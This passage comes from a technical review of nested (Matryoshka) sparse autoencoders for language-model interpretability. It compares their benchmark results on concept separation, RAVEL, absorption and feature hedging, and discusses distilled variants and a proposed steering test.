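Their table omits the number of deleted latents. The SCR gap of 0.08 is more than twice the smallest reliable difference reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for 10 or 20 deleted latents, but about equal to the one for 500. The TPP gap of 0.03 is below the smallest reliable difference for 20, 50 or 500 deleted latents. Two groups, each training its own dictionaries, have found that nested dictionaries score higher on SCR, but the TPP results add little evidence of an advantage.

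### Where the advantage disappears

At L0 values above 200, the nested dictionaries often no longer outperformed the others. One likely reason is that denser dictionaries of every design have less absorption. When 300 latents can be active on a token, there is less pressure to merge "Europe" into "France", so a loss that prevents the merger helps less.

The SCR advantage was also absent on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it could instead be that nesting helps only in models with a rich hierarchy of concepts. Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear advantage on a small model trained on chess games, and a slight disadvantage at high L0. That model has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a large number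 for it.

### Width, and the narrow dictionary inside

In SAEBench, the nested design was the only one whose concept separation generally improved with width. Absorption got worse with width for every design, but only slightly for the nested one. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the nested loss, which requires good reconstruction from short prefixes and so keeps the general latents that a wide standard dictionary splits into specific ones.

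More simply, a wide nested dictionary contains a narrow one. Its first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and they supply most of the active latents. Since standard dictionaries tend to do better on SCR when they are narrow, a nested dictionary with 65,000 latents should be compared with a standard one of about 2,000 latents as well as one of 65,000. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries to match each prefix of a nested one, but compared them only on reconstruction and on overlap between latents. If the narrow dictionary did equally well on SCR, the gain from nesting would come from a smaller effective width rather than from better directions. Nesting would still be useful, because one dictionary would offer both general and specific latents.

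The improvement with width may not extend to RAVEL, where the nested dictionaries that Vafaii and colleagues tested levelled off at large widths.

### The size of the lead on RAVEL

With TPP set aside and SCR partly discounted, the case that nested dictionaries disentangle attributes better depends mainly on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report that the nested design scored best on RAVEL at L0 values between 40 and 200, but they plot the scores without stating the margin.

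The margin on RAVEL must be much smaller than the 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.72 for BatchTopK, and a score 30% higher would be 0.94, well above SAEBench's supervised reference of 0.87.

SAEBench has one dictionary per design at each target L0, and three of its targets (40, 80 and 160) fall in the range where the nested design led. Averaging the lead over these three targets reduces noise about as much as averaging over three training seeds, so the smallest lead that can be told apart from noise is again between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on how much retraining changes the scores. The actual lead could easily fall between those values, and then the published runs are not enough to tell whether it is real.

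Less absorption may also not lead to higher RAVEL scores. *C2R*, Jin and colleagues' method, keeps the standard objective and adds a penalty on latents with similar directions. It cut absorption on Gemma-2-2B from 0.191 to 0.066, but they describe its RAVEL score as comparable to plain BatchTopK's. Either most RAVEL errors have other causes, the remaining absorption matters more than its size suggests, or the test is too noisy to detect the improvement. A nested dictionary's absorption is 0.036, not much lower than C2R's, so a clear RAVEL lead for nesting would probably need an explanation beyond absorption.

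These RAVEL comparisons all use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Jin and colleagues repeated their absorption tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, but their tables for those models do not include RAVEL.

### Feature hedging, the cost of short prefixes

The nested loss forces a few latents to reconstruct the whole input, which creates a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

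The Europe example shows why. Suppose "Europe" is present on 25% of inputs and "France" on a fifth of those, and a prefix has only one latent. The latent can point exactly along "Europe", or tilt towards "France" by an angle θ. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse for other European cities and better for French ones. If p₁ is the share of inputs with "Europe" alone and p₂ the share with both, the squared error is lowest when

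tan 2θ = 2p₂ / p₁

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.05, so θ is 13° and the best direction is (0.97, 0.23). The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. The latent's similarity to the specific feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one, which matches the formula.

Swapping this latent would damage the other attribute. On "Paris", where both components are 1, the latent is 1.20. Setting it to zero changes the activation from (1, 1) to (−0.17, 0.72), which removes slightly more than all of "Europe" but also 28% of "France". Absorption mainly prevents a swap from changing the continent, whereas hedging makes the swap also disturb the country. On RAVEL, nesting may therefore raise the cause score and lower the isolate score.

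| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the loss | sparsity | squared reconstruction error |
| Latents for both features | yes | only for one |
| Required relation between features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect of greater width | worse | better |
| Effect on the latent | encoder and decoder differ | encoder and decoder change alike |

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy between features. When Chanin and colleagues made two features more likely to occur together, the latent still mixed them under a weak L1 penalty, but not under a strong one. When they made the features less likely to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not correct this. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly.

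To measure hedging in real SAEs, they trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and continued for another 250 million. They also continued training the original without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should pull out the features mixed into them. The hedging score is how far the old decoder directions moved along the new latents' directions, minus how far they moved along 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the score was by far the highest at widths of 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero even at 65,536.

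The shortest prefix in the nested dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging is most severe. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, and that adjusting the prefix weights in the loss gives a better balance. Bussmann and colleagues found that giving less weight to the short prefixes made absorption and SCR worse, and recommended equal weights. The two findings are compatible because the absorption score does not penalise hedging, and the best weights depend on which fault matters more. RAVEL could in principle measure both faults, but its cause and isolate scores vary too much between evaluation runs to show the trade-off without several repeats.

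### Distilled nested dictionaries

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to improve the general latents by selecting those that recur across several rounds of training. They worked on the model, layer and width that SAEBench uses, and started from its published nested dictionary. Each round had three steps:

1. They scored the latents in the shortest prefix by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the model's prediction loss along the latent's decoder direction. This estimates how much the latent matters to the model's predictions.
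2. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, as a "core".
3. They trained a new nested dictionary in which every prefix included the core. They copied and froze the core's encoder weights, and started everything else afresh.

The cores from the last two of seven training rounds had 197 latents in common. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new dictionaries around these latents at six L0 targets from 20 to 640. When they used a random core of the same size instead, training drove the core's activity towards zero, so the selected latents are evidently useful for reconstruction.

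They report that the new dictionaries matched or beat ordinary nested ones on several SAEBench tests, most clearly on absorption and RAVEL, but that automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. They plot the scores without listing them, so the size of the RAVEL gain is as uncertain as the size of the ordinary nested dictionaries' lead.

Part of the gain could come from having more active latents. In the main version, core latents do not count towards the sparsity budget, so more latents are active than the target, and RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0. Martin-Linares and Ling address this by plotting scores against the measured L0 and by training a second version in which the core shares the budget. They say it follows the same overall trends. The baselines were SAEBench's published dictionaries rather than new ones trained with the same code, and the results rest on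 a single core from one series of rounds. Retraining the baseline with the same code and several seeds would show how much of the improvement comes from the core.

### Steering with nested dictionaries

AxBench and the later steering studies described above used dictionaries without nesting. None of the four evaluations of nested dictionaries discussed here (Bussmann et al., Karvonen et al., Jin et al., and Martin-Linares and Ling) includes an AxBench test. The closest test in SAEBench is unlearning. The experimenter picks 10 or 20 latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to large negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on biology questions among settings that preserve at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated subjects. Unlearning is not one of the five tests on which nested dictionaries scored best, and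 Gemma-2-2B answered only one of the available question sets well enough for the test to be meaningful.

There is little reason to expect nested dictionaries to improve steering much in AxBench, because steering there uses only the decoder direction. In the pattern Chanin and colleagues describe, absorption makes the general latent's encoder miss some inputs but leaves its decoder direction correct. Adding the "Europe" direction would therefore have the same effect whether or not the latent fires on Paris. Absorption also adds "Europe" to the direction of the specific "France" latent, but this may do little harm when the goal is text about France.

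Hedging changes the decoder direction of the general latent, so it could make steering worse. Chanin and colleagues expect it to worsen both detection and steering. If they are right, the first 2,048 latents of a nested dictionary should steer less precisely than latents for the same concepts in a standard dictionary, and the later latents should steer about as well as their standard counterparts.

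SAEBench's published dictionaries would allow a direct test, because they include nested and plain BatchTopK versions with the same width, target L0 and training data. The experimenter would take concepts from an outside list and choose latents by output score in both versions. Reporting the scores separately for each prefix would show whether hedging has the predicted effect. Gemma Scope 2 would be less suitable because it lacks otherwise identical SAEs without nesting, so a high steering score could come from the model, the layer or the sparsity rule rather than from nesting.
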